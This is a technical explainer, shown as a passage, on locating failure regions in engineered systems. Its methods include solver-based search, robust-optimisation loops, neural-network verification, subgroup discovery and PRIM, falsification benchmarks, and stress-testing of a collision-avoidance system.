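| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 (7 min) | 1.00 (9 min) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 (20 min) | 1.00 (18 min) |

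Three of the six searches finished with both the candidates and the Bayesian search for counterexamples switched on. Most of the gain came from the candidates, since adding the Bayesian search let one more search finish but improved none of the guarantees. Used alone, the Bayesian search helped with one model and hurt with two.

Yet the Bayesian search was very good at finding counterexamples. On model 0, it took about a sixth of a second to find each one, while the exact solver took about 40 seconds. Across all the runs, it failed to find a counterexample 23 times, and each time the exact solver confirmed that none existed. But it also failed to find a candidate 72 times, and each time the exact solver then found one. In one run on model 0, the Bayesian search spent 29 hours on 19 failed searches for candidates, and the exact solver then found all 19 in eight minutes.

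The difference is probably due to the size of the area searched. A counterexample has to lie in one small stability region, while a candidate can lie anywhere in the range except where earlier rounds have excluded settings.

Brauße and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimisation is very good at finding counterexamples in spaces with many dimensions. In a sense, every forward search already contains a reversed one, because step 2 looks for bad points, but it looks for single points in a small box. When the whole procedure is reversed to search for failures, step 1 looks for bad points across the entire range, which is where the Bayesian search stopped too early 72 times out of 72. Its excellent record would apply to step 2, which would then look for good points inside a bad region.

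Brauße and colleagues included no measurements of the reversed direction with their 2024 proposal, and nobody seems to have published any since. The project's public repository lists root cause analysis among the supported functions, but its two examples on real Intel data are forward optimisations. Each has eight variables and usually takes between one and three hours. Reversed searches could be faster or slower. The solver may find a large failure region within a few rounds if such regions are common, but if there are none, it has to exclude every failing setting before it can establish that.

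### Pessimising oracles

Engineers who design for uncertain conditions have used a similar loop for decades. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) call the inner search a *pessimising oracle*, a subroutine that takes a fixed design and finds the conditions under which it does worst. The outer loop starts with only normal conditions and finds the best design for them. It then runs the oracle on that design, adds the resulting conditions to its list and optimises again.

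For some problems, an exact oracle needs almost no computation. If COM always falls as the temperature rises, the worst temperature for any board is 70 °C, so no search is needed. If the response is a weighted sum of several uncertain quantities, each within its own range, the oracle sets each quantity to the end of its range that makes the response worse. When there is no such shortcut, Mutapcic and Boyd allow an approximate oracle, such as a local search from several random starting points. The method then loses its guarantee, and they say that nobody can be sure even whether a given design meets its requirements.

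In their simulations, about 10 rounds were typically enough. If each optimisation started from the previous answer, the whole series took about three or four times as much work as designing for normal conditions alone, not counting the oracle's work. The list of conditions stays short because most conditions never affect the design. In a test on radiation treatment planning, *Reducing the set of considered scenarios in robust optimization* (2025) compared loops of this kind with a single optimisation over every scenario. The loops produced plans of the same quality in less time in every case, and those that began with only the normal scenario were usually the fastest.

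*Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) lists at least six names for this idea, including scenario relaxation, outer approximation and the implementor-adversarial framework, and uses "optimization-pessimization" itself. Other parts of GearSAT also resemble methods in this literature. The method in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) can only determine whether a design of a given quality exists, so it finds the best quality by repeatedly halving the search range, as Intel's optimiser does. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) extends the loop to certain problems where the worst case is hard to find, by splitting the range of conditions into pieces and ruling pieces out.

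A counterexample in the robust-design loop applies more widely than one in GearSAT's stability check. In the loop, it is a condition, such as a hot day, under which every later design has to work, so it can improve designs far from the one that exposed it. A counterexample in GearSAT's check is a setting, and it rules out only the settings around it. This may be why 10 rounds are often enough for the robust-design loop, while some of the Intel searches went through thousands.

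Reversing either loop turns the inner search into an ordinary optimiser that looks for the best board in the neighbourhood of a bad one. This makes approximate methods more tolerable, because overlooking a good point does less harm than letting an unsafe design pass, as a forward search does when it overlooks a bad point. The engineer would wrongly believe that a whole region fails when a few boards in it work, but she would probably want to avoid that region anyway.

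### Certifying failure in a neural network

SMLP's solvers are general-purpose, but a specialised program can use the structure of neural networks. Such programs mostly handle networks of *ReLU neurons*, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. The toy response max(0, p) is a network with a single neuron. Fixing which neurons are "on" (positive) and which are "off" reduces the whole network to a linear formula, and finding a failing point is then a routine calculation. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations, too many to check one by one.

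*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, to handle ReLU neurons without trying every combination of on and off states. The program either proves that a network has a given property or returns a counterexample. In a small area, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout, so the solver doesn't need to consider their on and off cases separately. That probably explains why, in the Intel results with Bayesian search enabled for both jobs, the exact solver took 3 to 7 seconds on average to certify a stability region but more than a minute to find a candidate in the full range.

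Any such verifier can certify a failure region. The user draws a box around a failing point and asks the verifier to prove that every response in the box is unacceptable. Many verifiers start by computing rough bounds on the response. If the response is max(0, p) and p is between 0.5 and 1.5, the response is also between 0.5 and 1.5, so every point exceeds the 0.1 limit and no search is needed. Rough bounds can also be too loose to prove failure. The response max(0, p) + max(0, 1 − p) equals 1 everywhere between p = 0 and p = 1, so the whole interval fails. But each term alone can be as low as 0, so adding their lower bounds shows only that the response is at least 0. If the verifier splits the interval in half, one term is at least 0.5 throughout each half, which completes the proof. Splitting a region until the bounds are tight enough is called *branch and bound*.

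*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose which box to verify. The method starts from an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. It samples around this input to get a region that is too large, then shrinks the region until a verifier can prove that the network misclassifies everything inside, while keeping the volume as large as possible. Unlike GearSAT, it does not fix the radius in advance. It can prove that a region fails, but it cannot prove that an area is free of failures when it finds no adversarial example there.

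A more ambitious aim is to map the whole set of failing inputs, which is the preimage of the unacceptable responses. The exact set is usually too complicated to write down, so researchers approximate it from outside or inside. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes a shape that is certain to contain every failing input. Everything outside the shape is safe, but some of what is inside may be safe too. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) computes pieces that lie entirely within the set, so every input in them fails. Only these pieces are failure regions in the sense used here, although the outer shape is more useful for finding where it is safe to operate.

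A verifier can also find which variables matter, which a counterexample, a box or a preimage doesn't show. Suppose a board fails with a particular package path, trace length, impedance and temperature. The verifier checks whether the board would still fail at every allowed temperature if the other values stayed the same. If so, the temperature stays free. If not, it goes back to its original value. The verifier then does the same for each of the other variables, leaving free any it has already freed. The values still fixed at the end are called an *abductive explanation*. They guarantee the failure in the model, and none of them can be freed without losing that guarantee. This takes only one query per variable, though a different order may lead to a different set. A tool from USI Verification and Security, a research group in Lugano, can compute such explanations with a network verifier,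 along with more flexible regions in which a network's classification provably stays the same.

### How hard it is to find, count and scale

No verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) equals 1 exactly when a or b is 1, and 1 − a represents "not a". A network can therefore count how many conditions of a logical puzzle an assignment satisfies. To prevent inputs between 0 and 1 from reaching the full count, the network can subtract a − max(0, 2a − 1) for each input, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The output then equals the total number of conditions only when the input solves the puzzle. If that output counts as a failure, finding a single failing point is as hard as solving the puzzle, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

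Counting failures is harder still. If the same network's inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, the number of failing inputs equals the number of solutions to the puzzle. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that #P-complete problems are much harder than finding one solution. The paper therefore also offers a randomised method, which gives bounds on the count that hold with a stated probability. Such bounds are often enough for an engineer, because whether 11% or 12% of settings fail seldom changes what she does next. She can also estimate such a figure from a few thousand random samples, so exact methods are more valuable when failures are so rare that sampling would find none.

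The leading specialised verifiers for neural networks have settled some queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. VGG-16 has been among the test problems at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, since 2022. Brauße and colleagues acknowledge that such verifiers scale much further than SMLP with its 5 to 20 variables.

The gap is narrower than it looks from these figures, because the tasks differ. A query about VGG-16 concerns tiny changes to one given picture, so it corresponds to step 2 of the procedure with the candidate already supplied. SMLP also has to search the entire range for a candidate. Networks that verifiers have checked over large parts of their input range tend to be much smaller than VGG-16, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.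 A natural combination would use a search that needs little compute to propose failing points and a specialised verifier to certify the regions around them. It could not prove that no failure region exists, but that may matter little to an engineer who already knows that some of her boards fail.

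## How can failure regions be found in recorded data?

An exact solver needs a formula to search, but many engineers who have to explain a failure have only a table of results, with one row per test and one column per measured variable. Subgroup discovery, SMLP's other way of finding failure regions, works directly on such a table. A *subgroup* is the set of records that satisfy a short list of conditions on the variables. SMLP uses the open-source package pysubgroup to search for subgroups with many failures.

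The result is a failure region and its failure rate, such as "30% of these boards fail". The table contains no information about settings that nobody tried.

### Conditions and combinations

*Subgroup Discovery*, Atzmueller's review of the field, describes a subgroup by joining several basic conditions with "and". Each condition fixes the value of one variable or limits it to a range, for example "trace of at most 2 inches". A *quality function* scores every subgroup, and the program returns the best few, or all those scoring above some threshold.

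The number of combinations grows quickly as more variables are combined. With 20 variables, each cut into five ranges, there are 100 single conditions, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples, a total of 147,350 candidates. A computer can easily check that many against a thousand records. But fixed ranges may straddle the value at which failures begin, and letting the program also merge neighbouring ranges raises the total above three million.

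Some programs save time by extending only the best few conditions. This can miss failures that depend on a combination. Suppose boards fail when the trace is short and the impedance is high, or when the trace is long and the impedance is low. Each of the four conditions may then have an average failure rate on its own, so the program drops them all before trying the pairs.

### The score that replaces the objective

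Brauße and colleagues point out that quality functions do the job that objectives do in optimisation. One widely used family is

q = (n/N)ᵃ × (p − p₀)

where n is the number of records in the subgroup, N the number in the table, p the failure rate inside the subgroup and p₀ the overall rate. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much size counts. (Atzmueller writes n in place of n/N, which changes the scores but not their order.)

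Suppose that 50 of 1,000 simulated boards fail, so p₀ is 0.05. Subgroup A contains 100 boards, of which 30 fail, and subgroup B contains 10, of which 9 fail.

| Subgroup | Share of records | Failure rate minus overall rate | Score at a = 1 | Score at a = 0.5 | Score at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.079 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.0085 | 0.085 | 0.85 |

At a = 1, the score is the number of failures above the expected number, divided by the total number of boards. A hundred average boards would include 5 failures, so A has 25 more than expected and scores 25/1,000 = 0.025. B has only 8.5 more than expected, so it scores lower. Below about a = 0.53 the order reverses, so B scores higher at a = 0.5.

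Both answers are valid. An engineer who wants to remove as many failures as possible should start with A. If she wants a clear clue to one particular fault, B is probably more useful, because nearly everything in it fails. At a = 0, size doesn't affect the score, so a single failing board gets the top score of 0.95, and she would also have to set a minimum size.

Swapping good and bad is much simpler here than in SMLP's formula. Marking the passing boards instead of the failing ones only changes the sign of p − p₀, so the subgroup with the highest score for failures has the lowest score for passes.

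The response can also be left as a number. The program then looks for subgroups whose average COM is lower than the overall average. This accounts for how badly boards fail, but a few very bad boards can lower the average of a subgroup in which most boards work.

With the right bounds, a program can find the best subgroup without scoring every candidate. Adding a condition can only remove records. At best, it removes every pass and keeps every failure, which at a = 1 gives a score of 0.95 × (number of failures)/1,000. Once the program has found A, which scores 0.025, it can skip any subgroup with 26 failures or fewer, and every narrower subgroup within it, because the best possible score there is 0.0247. The search guarantees, much as an exact solver does, that no listed combination scores higher than the one it returns, but only on the thousand boards in the table.

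### Debugging a sleep state at Intel

Khasidashvili's 2022 paper on debugging describes an industrial case involving Package-C8, one of the deeper sleep states of an Intel processor. To enter it, the processor waits until all its cores are asleep, empties its last-level cache, cuts several voltages to zero and switches off the main clock. To wake up, it reverses these steps. This involves many hardware and software modules, so when a test fails, engineers usually have to follow the trace from one module to the next and call in a specialist for each.

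Khasidashvili turned the logs of many tests into a table. Each row is one attempt at the sequence, and it passes if all the expected events happened in the right order. The columns mostly record whether an event occurred, how often, how long it took and whether it came before some other event. They include events outside the expected sequence, because the aim was to explain the failure, not just find the step where it became visible.

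He searched the table with a relative of subgroup discovery that he and a colleague had developed at Intel. Khasidashvili and Norman (2021), in *Feature range analysis*, describe its purpose as isolating failures that share a root cause. The program works in four stages:

1. Choose the variables most closely related to failure, plus some that add information the others lack.
2. Cut these into ranges, which may overlap, and keep the best ranges.
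3. Combine the surviving ranges in pairs and keep the best pairs.
4. Build triples from the surviving ranges and pairs in the same way.

Two conditions together can separate failing tests from passing ones better than either does alone. In one data set, a certain signal never took the value 4 in 67 failing tests and 3 passing ones. A timer event stayed out of a certain range in the same 67 failing tests, but also in 106 passing ones. No passing test met both conditions.

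For debugging, Khasidashvili prefers to rank ranges by failure rate first and use size only to break ties. In his example of 80 tests with 20 failures, one range covers 10 failures and no passes, while another covers 13 failures and 7 passes. The a = 1 score is slightly higher for the second range (0.1 against 0.094), but the first fully explains the tests it covers. Taken literally, his rule ranks a range with one failure and no passes above a range with a thousand failures and one pass, so someone still has to check the sizes.

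An engineer picks one of the suggested ranges, sets aside the failures it explains and runs the program again on the rest. The first trial used a synthetic set of 200 failing and 247 passing tests. In 115 of the failures, and in none of the passes, the clock had never switched off. Further rounds split the other 85 failures by how far the processor had got when its wake-up timer went off. One group seemed to get stuck just before the sleep state, but the table had no data from the module involved. When that data arrived, it showed that the processor was working properly and the tests' own checks were wrong.

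The largest data set had 2,626 failures, 200 passes and 944 columns. A single condition covered 2,619 of the failures and no passes. A second round split the remaining seven failures into groups of four, two and one, which was enough to find the causes of all seven. Each round took up to about two minutes.

These results are impressive, but the first round on that data set also found more than twenty conditions that each covered over 94% of the failures and no passes. Khasidashvili acknowledges that they can't all be the root cause and leaves the engineer to decide which explanation is right, since variables that change together match the failures equally well in a table. He also reports a significant gain in productivity, but doesn't compare debugging times with and without the method.

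Searches often return long lists of near-identical explanations. One remedy is to reduce a failure's weight each time a chosen range covers it, for example to 0.4 after the first time and 0.16 after the second, which directs the search towards failures that are still unexplained. Across eight data sets with 9,025 failures, this cut the number that no perfect range explained from 1,769 to 1,599. The pysubgroup package, which lacks this feature, left 2,769 unexplained, although it did better than Intel's program on one of the eight data sets. SMLP relies on pysubgroup, so engineers who use it to find root causes may have to remove the duplicates themselves.

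### An optimiser's method, turned on failing plans

Statisticians built an optimiser for regions long before SMLP. Friedman and Fisher's Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) looks for boxes in which the average response is high. In *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999), they present many questions about data as noisy optimisation problems and mention unusually small values as well as large ones, so they evidently saw that the method would also work for low responses.

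PRIM starts with a box that contains every record. For each variable, it considers cutting off the 5% of records with the highest values or the 5% with the lowest. It makes the cut that leaves the highest average outcome in the box, then repeats. The method is called "patient" because its cuts are small. After 14 cuts the box still holds almost half the records, so one bad cut does limited harm. A method that splits the data in two each time can make only a few splits, so a bad one does more harm. PRIM usually stops when about 20 records remain, and the user chooses one box from the whole nested series.

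Policy analysts adopted PRIM to find the conditions under which a plan fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes running the analysis "backward" by starting with a plan, simulating it in many possible futures, and identifying what distinguishes the futures in which it fails. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) calls this *scenario discovery* and presents software for it. A scenario here is a set of conditions, such as high fuel prices combined with low rainfall, under which a policy has unacceptable results. The plan's own settings (its knobs) stay fixed during the search, and only the inputs vary. For the circuit board, the equivalent would be to take one finished design and search for the operating conditions under which it fails.

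Analysts judge a box by its coverage, density and interpretability. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, *density* is the share of the box's records that are failures, and *interpretability* is the number of variables the box restricts, where fewer is better. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) treats these three measures as separate objectives. Subgroup A has higher coverage than subgroup B (60% against 18%) but lower density (30% against 90%). The exponent a fixes this trade-off between coverage and density before the search, while PRIM produces a series of boxes from which the user chooses afterwards.

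PRIM never undoes a cut during this process. As Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, it can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, like many simple hill-climbing optimisers. They run PRIM many times on random samples of the records and variables, and keep the boxes that no other box beats.

Analysts use scenario discovery when nobody knows how likely different futures are, so they usually spread their simulations evenly over the possible range. A density of 30% then means that the plan fails in 30% of the box's volume. This is a 30% probability of failure only if every future in the box is equally likely.

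### Fewer simulations

PRIM needs plenty of data. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov (2019) ran it on 100 simulations of a system with five variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, that fails when the first is above 0.6 and the second above 0.8. Failures fill 8% of the space, and only nine of the simulations failed. The final box had to contain at least 20 records, so at least 11 of them were passes. The box also restricted two variables that had no effect, because nine failures leave gaps along every axis and PRIM cut into them.

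Even with 400 simulations, PRIM can't reliably identify which slice has the fewest failures when it makes its first cut. Each possible cut removes a slice containing 20 records. If the system's true failure rate in a slice is 8%, the rate among its 20 records will typically be off by about 6 percentage points.

REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) first fits a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the simulations. It then draws many new points, typically 100,000, uses the forest to predict whether each one fails, and runs PRIM on the predictions. In the example with 400 simulations, this reduced the typical error for one slice from about 6 percentage points to 1.4. The remaining error comes from the forest, so drawing more points will not remove it.

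Arzamasov tested this on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electrical grid, and checked the boxes on 10,000 new points for each. With 400 simulations, the average density of the final box was 81% for ordinary PRIM and 93% for REDS. PRIM needed 1,600 simulations to reach 91%, which is the basis for the reported saving of 75%. On functions with some irrelevant variables, PRIM restricted an average of 2.8 of them at 400 simulations, while one version of REDS restricted 0.1. Running PRIM repeatedly on random samples, as Kwakkel and Cunningham suggest, raised the density by less than one percentage point.

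The published version, *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021), gives a more cautious estimate of the saving, at 50–75% on average, depending on the measure of quality. Cudré-Mauroux reran the code for *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper* and obtained the same results, apart from negligible differences and slower running times.

REDS requires knowing where to draw the new points. This is easy for a simulation, because the user chooses the inputs, but with measured data the user must first estimate which combinations of values occur together. Arzamasov (2020), in *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*, added such an estimate and found better subgroups on most of the data sets tried.

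### Where a classifier goes wrong

The same search works when the failure is a mistake by a machine-learning model. The records are cases the model has classified, and the subgroups with many mistakes are called *error slices*. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may still be wrong far more often on one kind of case.

*A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) uses records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. A commercial algorithm had scored each defendant's risk of reoffending. The mistake of interest is the false positive, a defendant rated high-risk who did not reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of these defendants among all who did not reoffend.

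| Defendants | Share of all defendants | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 8.8% |
| Under 27 | 31% | 15.5% |
| More than 3 prior offences | 29% | 21.9% |
| More than 8 prior offences | 11% | 38.4% |
| Under 27 with more than 3 prior offences | 5% | 37.7% |

The cut-off strongly affects which regions a program finds. A program that divides defendants only at three prior offences would miss how much worse the rate is above eight. If it divides them only at eight and requires each region to cover at least 5% of the data, it would never report that young defendants with several offences also have a high rate, because defendants under 27 with more than eight prior offences make up just 1% of the data. Pastor and colleagues therefore build a tree of ranges for each variable, with wide ranges at the top and narrow ones below, so that the search can use the width that suits each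 combination.

Their search ranks slices by the difference from the overall rate, as the formula above does at a = 0, and relies on the minimum share to exclude tiny groups. It also computes a *t-value* for each slice, which compares the difference with the variation expected by chance. This is a reasonable check on a single slice, but it is too lenient for the most striking slices picked from thousands.

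### Patterns that arise by chance

A search through enough combinations will find clusters of failures even if the failures occur at random. Machine Learning Times reports that the data scientist John Elder calls this danger "vast search".

In the earlier example, suppose that the 50 failures among 1,000 boards have nothing to do with any of the 20 variables. A combination of three ranges covers about eight boards on average. The probability that at least four of a given eight boards failed is about 1 in 3,000, but there are 142,500 such combinations. The engineer can therefore expect chance alone to produce nearly 50 subgroups in which at least half the boards failed, which is at least ten times the overall rate.

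The simplest correction is to multiply each subgroup's probability of arising by chance by the number of candidates, and to trust the subgroup only if the result is below a small threshold such as 0.05. With 147,350 candidates, five failures in eight boards would not pass this test and six would just pass. Subgroup B, with nine failures in ten, passes easily because its probability of about 1 in 100 billion rises only to about 1 in a million after the correction. The number of candidates has to include every combination the program could have reported, even those it skipped to save time.

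This correction is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, because tests of nearly identical subgroups are not independent. A fairer test is to shuffle the pass and fail labels among the boards, rerun the entire search and record the best score. After a thousand shuffles, the engineer knows what best scores arise by chance, and she can trust a subgroup in the real data that scores higher than nearly all of them.

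Another remedy is to search one part of the data and test the findings on the rest. If the search produces five subgroups, only those five tests need correction. The held-out records also give a less biased estimate of each subgroup's failure rate. Even a real subgroup tends to look worse in the data used for the search, because the search is more likely to pick groups that happened to have a few extra failures. However, failures are often scarce, and splitting the data makes them scarcer. Splitting 1,000 boards in half leaves about 25 failures on each side, and perhaps five boards from subgroup B.

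PRIM users sometimes hold back records to choose among the nested boxes. Because those records influence the result, a fair test needs a third set, like the 10,000 fresh points in Arzamasov's experiments. The points that REDS labels with its forest can't be used for this test, because 100,000 predictions based on 400 simulations add no evidence beyond those simulations.

If the system is still available, the best test is to run it again inside the suspected region. Twenty new boards from subgroup A should include about six failures if its 30% failure rate is real, and about one if the pattern arose by chance.

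## Which failure should a test search look for: the worst, the nearest, the likeliest or the widest?

An engineer who can still run the system, or a simulation of it, can choose each new test based on the results of earlier ones. This turns the search for failures back into an optimisation problem, so she has to decide what to optimise. The most severe failure, the one closest to normal operation, the most probable one and the one with the most failing neighbours may be four different points.

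*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers searches of this kind for cars, aircraft and other machines controlled by software. The searches treat the system as a *black box*, choosing the conditions and observing the outcome without using knowledge of its internal workings. The most basic task is *falsification*, which means finding any conditions that make the system violate a stated requirement. The design is usually finished before the search begins, so the design knobs stay fixed and only the inputs vary.

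### Turning a requirement into a margin

Random tests will eventually find a common failure, but a pass doesn't indicate where to test next. Falsification tools therefore compute the margin of every run, called its *robustness*, and search for inputs that reduce it. An input that makes the margin negative is a counterexample.

The response in these problems is usually a signal that changes over time, so engineers write the requirement in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give an example for a simulated automatic transmission, whose inputs are the throttle and the brake. The speed v has to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

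□[0,20] (v < 120)

The box means "always", and the brackets give the period in seconds. Suppose that a run produces these speeds:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 61 | 94 | 112 | 117 |
| 120 minus speed | 120 | 59 | 26 | 8 | 3 |

The margin of an "always" requirement is the smallest value in the bottom row, here 3. A run that peaked at 119 would also pass, but its margin of 1 would show that the search was getting closer to a failure. A run that peaked at 122 would fail with a margin of −2.

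For "eventually", the margin is the largest value instead. If the car also had to reach a speed of 100 at some point, the margin would be 117 − 100 = 17. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, so the two requirements together have a margin of 3, the smaller of 3 and 17. "Or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

The tool has to read the signal often enough, because this table would not show a brief peak of 121 at 17 seconds. FalCAuN, a tool in Khandait and colleagues' report, reads signals only at intervals, which is partly why an independent check did not confirm all the failures it reported.

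Mixing quantities with different units can also hide progress towards a failure. A second requirement for the transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the margin is the larger of the margins for "not P" and Q. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 33. The margin is then 400, the larger of 400 for "not P" and 2 for Q. Raising the peak speed to 40 changes the 2 to −5, but the overall margin stays at 400, so it gives the search no sign that one of the two conditions for a violation is now met. A tool called ForeSee avoids this by choosing one part of the formula at a time and minimising the margin of that part alone.

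### How well the tools find failures

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for such tools, and eight took part in 2026. Each had ten trials per requirement, and most were limited to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table compares three of them with random testing on two requirements for the transmission. The car must keep to a speed limit of 120, and after shifting into fourth gear it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. The averages include only the trials that found a failure.

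| Search | Speed limit: successful trials | Speed limit: average simulations | Fourth gear: successful trials | Fourth gear: average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 48 |
| ForeSee | 8 of 10 | 473 | 10 of 10 | 40 |
| CRLFal | 10 of 10 | 31 | 10 of 10 | 23 |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 161 |

Random testing found no way to break the speed limit in 15,000 simulations, so such failures probably fill less than 0.02% of the input range. CRLFal, which trains a neural network to choose the inputs step by step, needed about 31 simulations to find one.

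GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to suggest inputs and gives it the margins of earlier tests. Its first simulation broke the speed limit every time, presumably because the model could infer from the signal names that full throttle and no brake would make the car go fast. On the gear requirement, which has no such obvious answer, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others.

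### Six goals and one example

These tools stop as soon as the margin turns negative. A negative margin shows that a requirement can fail, but which failure the tools return depends on the path the search took. An engineer who wants a particular kind of failure has to choose an objective that favours it.

Suppose that a system has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently. Each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search covers values from −6 to 6. There are two ways to fail:

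- Failure A occurs whenever x₁ is 3 or more. It is mild, with a margin of −1, and its probability is 0.00135.
- Failure B occurs within 0.2 of the point (−5, 0). It is severe, with a margin of −10, but its probability is only about 8 in 100 million.

The margin is positive everywhere else. In the table below, m(x) is the margin at the point x = (x₁, x₂), and p(x) is the probability density, which measures how likely inputs near x are. Normal operation is the point (0, 0).

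| Goal | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | minimise m(x) | any point in B |
| Nearest | minimise the distance from x to (0, 0), subject to m(x) < 0 | (3, 0), on the edge of A |
| Likeliest | maximise p(x), subject to m(x) < 0 | (3, 0), on the edge of A |
| Widest | maximise r, subject to m(x′) < 0 for every x′ within r of x | a circle of radius 1.5 inside A, with its centre at x₁ = 4.5 |
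| Boundary | find every point where m changes sign | the line x₁ = 3 and the circle around B |
| Varied | choose k points with m(x) < 0, maximising the smallest distance between any two | for k = 2, one point in each |

The nearest failure is also the most likely one here because the density depends only on the distance from (0, 0). The two can differ if one input varies more than the other. Suppose that x₂ had a standard deviation of 2, and that the system also failed whenever x₂ was 4 or more. The nearest failure would still be (3, 0), but (0, 4) would be about 12 times as likely, because it would be only two standard deviations from (0, 0) instead of three.

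Neither goal leads to a failure that persists under every small change to the input. At (3, 0), the slightest decrease in x₁ makes the system pass. Every input within 1.5 of (4.5, 0) also fails, but inputs near that point are about 280 times less likely than inputs near (3, 0). An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure on imprecise equipment should choose (4.5, 0), but (3, 0) is the better choice for learning what will go wrong first in service.

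The worst failure is hard to find. B covers less than 0.1% of the search range, so random testing would hit it about once in 1,100 tests. If the margin declines steadily towards A with no sign of B, a search that follows the slope will end up in A and report the mild failure there as the worst.

The varied set includes both failures only by luck. The two chosen points are about 12.7 apart, compared with 12.4 for two opposite corners of A. If the range of x₂ were −7 to 7, the corners of A would be about 14.3 apart and the search would select them instead. Distance between inputs is a poor guide to whether two failures have different causes, so it may be better to measure variety by what the system does, such as which requirement it violates.

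A is about 16,000 times as probable as B, so B accounts for more expected damage only if each occurrence does over 16,000 times as much damage. That can be true when A is a warning light and B is a crash. We can use the margin to compare the damage only if the margin measures it. A speed of 140 has a lower margin than a speed of 121, but missing a requirement by more doesn't always do more damage.

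### The nearest and the likeliest failure

Banks run a search like this in *reverse stress tests*, which start with the bank's collapse and work back to scenarios that would cause it. An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and works out the losses. The bank learns most from the mildest or most plausible combination of events that would ruin it, such as a small rise in defaults while depositors withdraw a tenth of their money. Minimising the margin would be pointless, because it would only find the scenario in which every borrower defaults at once.

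Reliability engineers have looked for the likeliest failure since the 1970s, mainly as a shortcut to the failure rate. Their *first-order reliability method* finds the most probable point on the boundary between pass and fail, then treats the boundary as a straight line through that point. With standard normal inputs, the failure rate depends only on the line's distance from the origin. In the example the distance is 3, which gives a failure rate of 0.00135. This is exact for A, whose boundary is straight, but it omits B, which is too rare to matter to the total.

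A curved boundary can make the method's estimate badly wrong. If the system failed everywhere outside a circle of radius 3 around (0, 0), the nearest failure would still be 3 away and the estimate would be 0.00135, but the true rate would be 0.011, about eight times as high. A second-order version of the method allows for curvature near the chosen point.

Relying on one failure point is especially risky for an optimised design, as Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) explain in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*. Moving the design away from its nearest failure brings it closer to others, so the best design with d inputs ends up between d + 1 equally probable failure points, and an estimate based on one of them leaves out the rest.

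### Stress-testing a collision-avoidance system

The most likely failure is harder to find when it takes a whole sequence of events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for such sequences in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them, for example, to climb or descend. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

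The search drew a starting position from a statistical model of US air traffic and kept it fixed. A learning algorithm then controlled how the pilots flew, second by second, for up to 50 seconds. When ACAS X issued an instruction, the simulated pilots obeyed it after a delay of 5 seconds, or 3 seconds for later instructions. The algorithm's reward had three parts:

- a bonus if the flight ended in a near collision
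- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it did not
- the logarithm of the probability density of each manoeuvre along the way.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable path that ends in a near collision earns the highest reward. Among such paths, the reward doesn't depend on how close the aircraft came, so this objective ignores severity.

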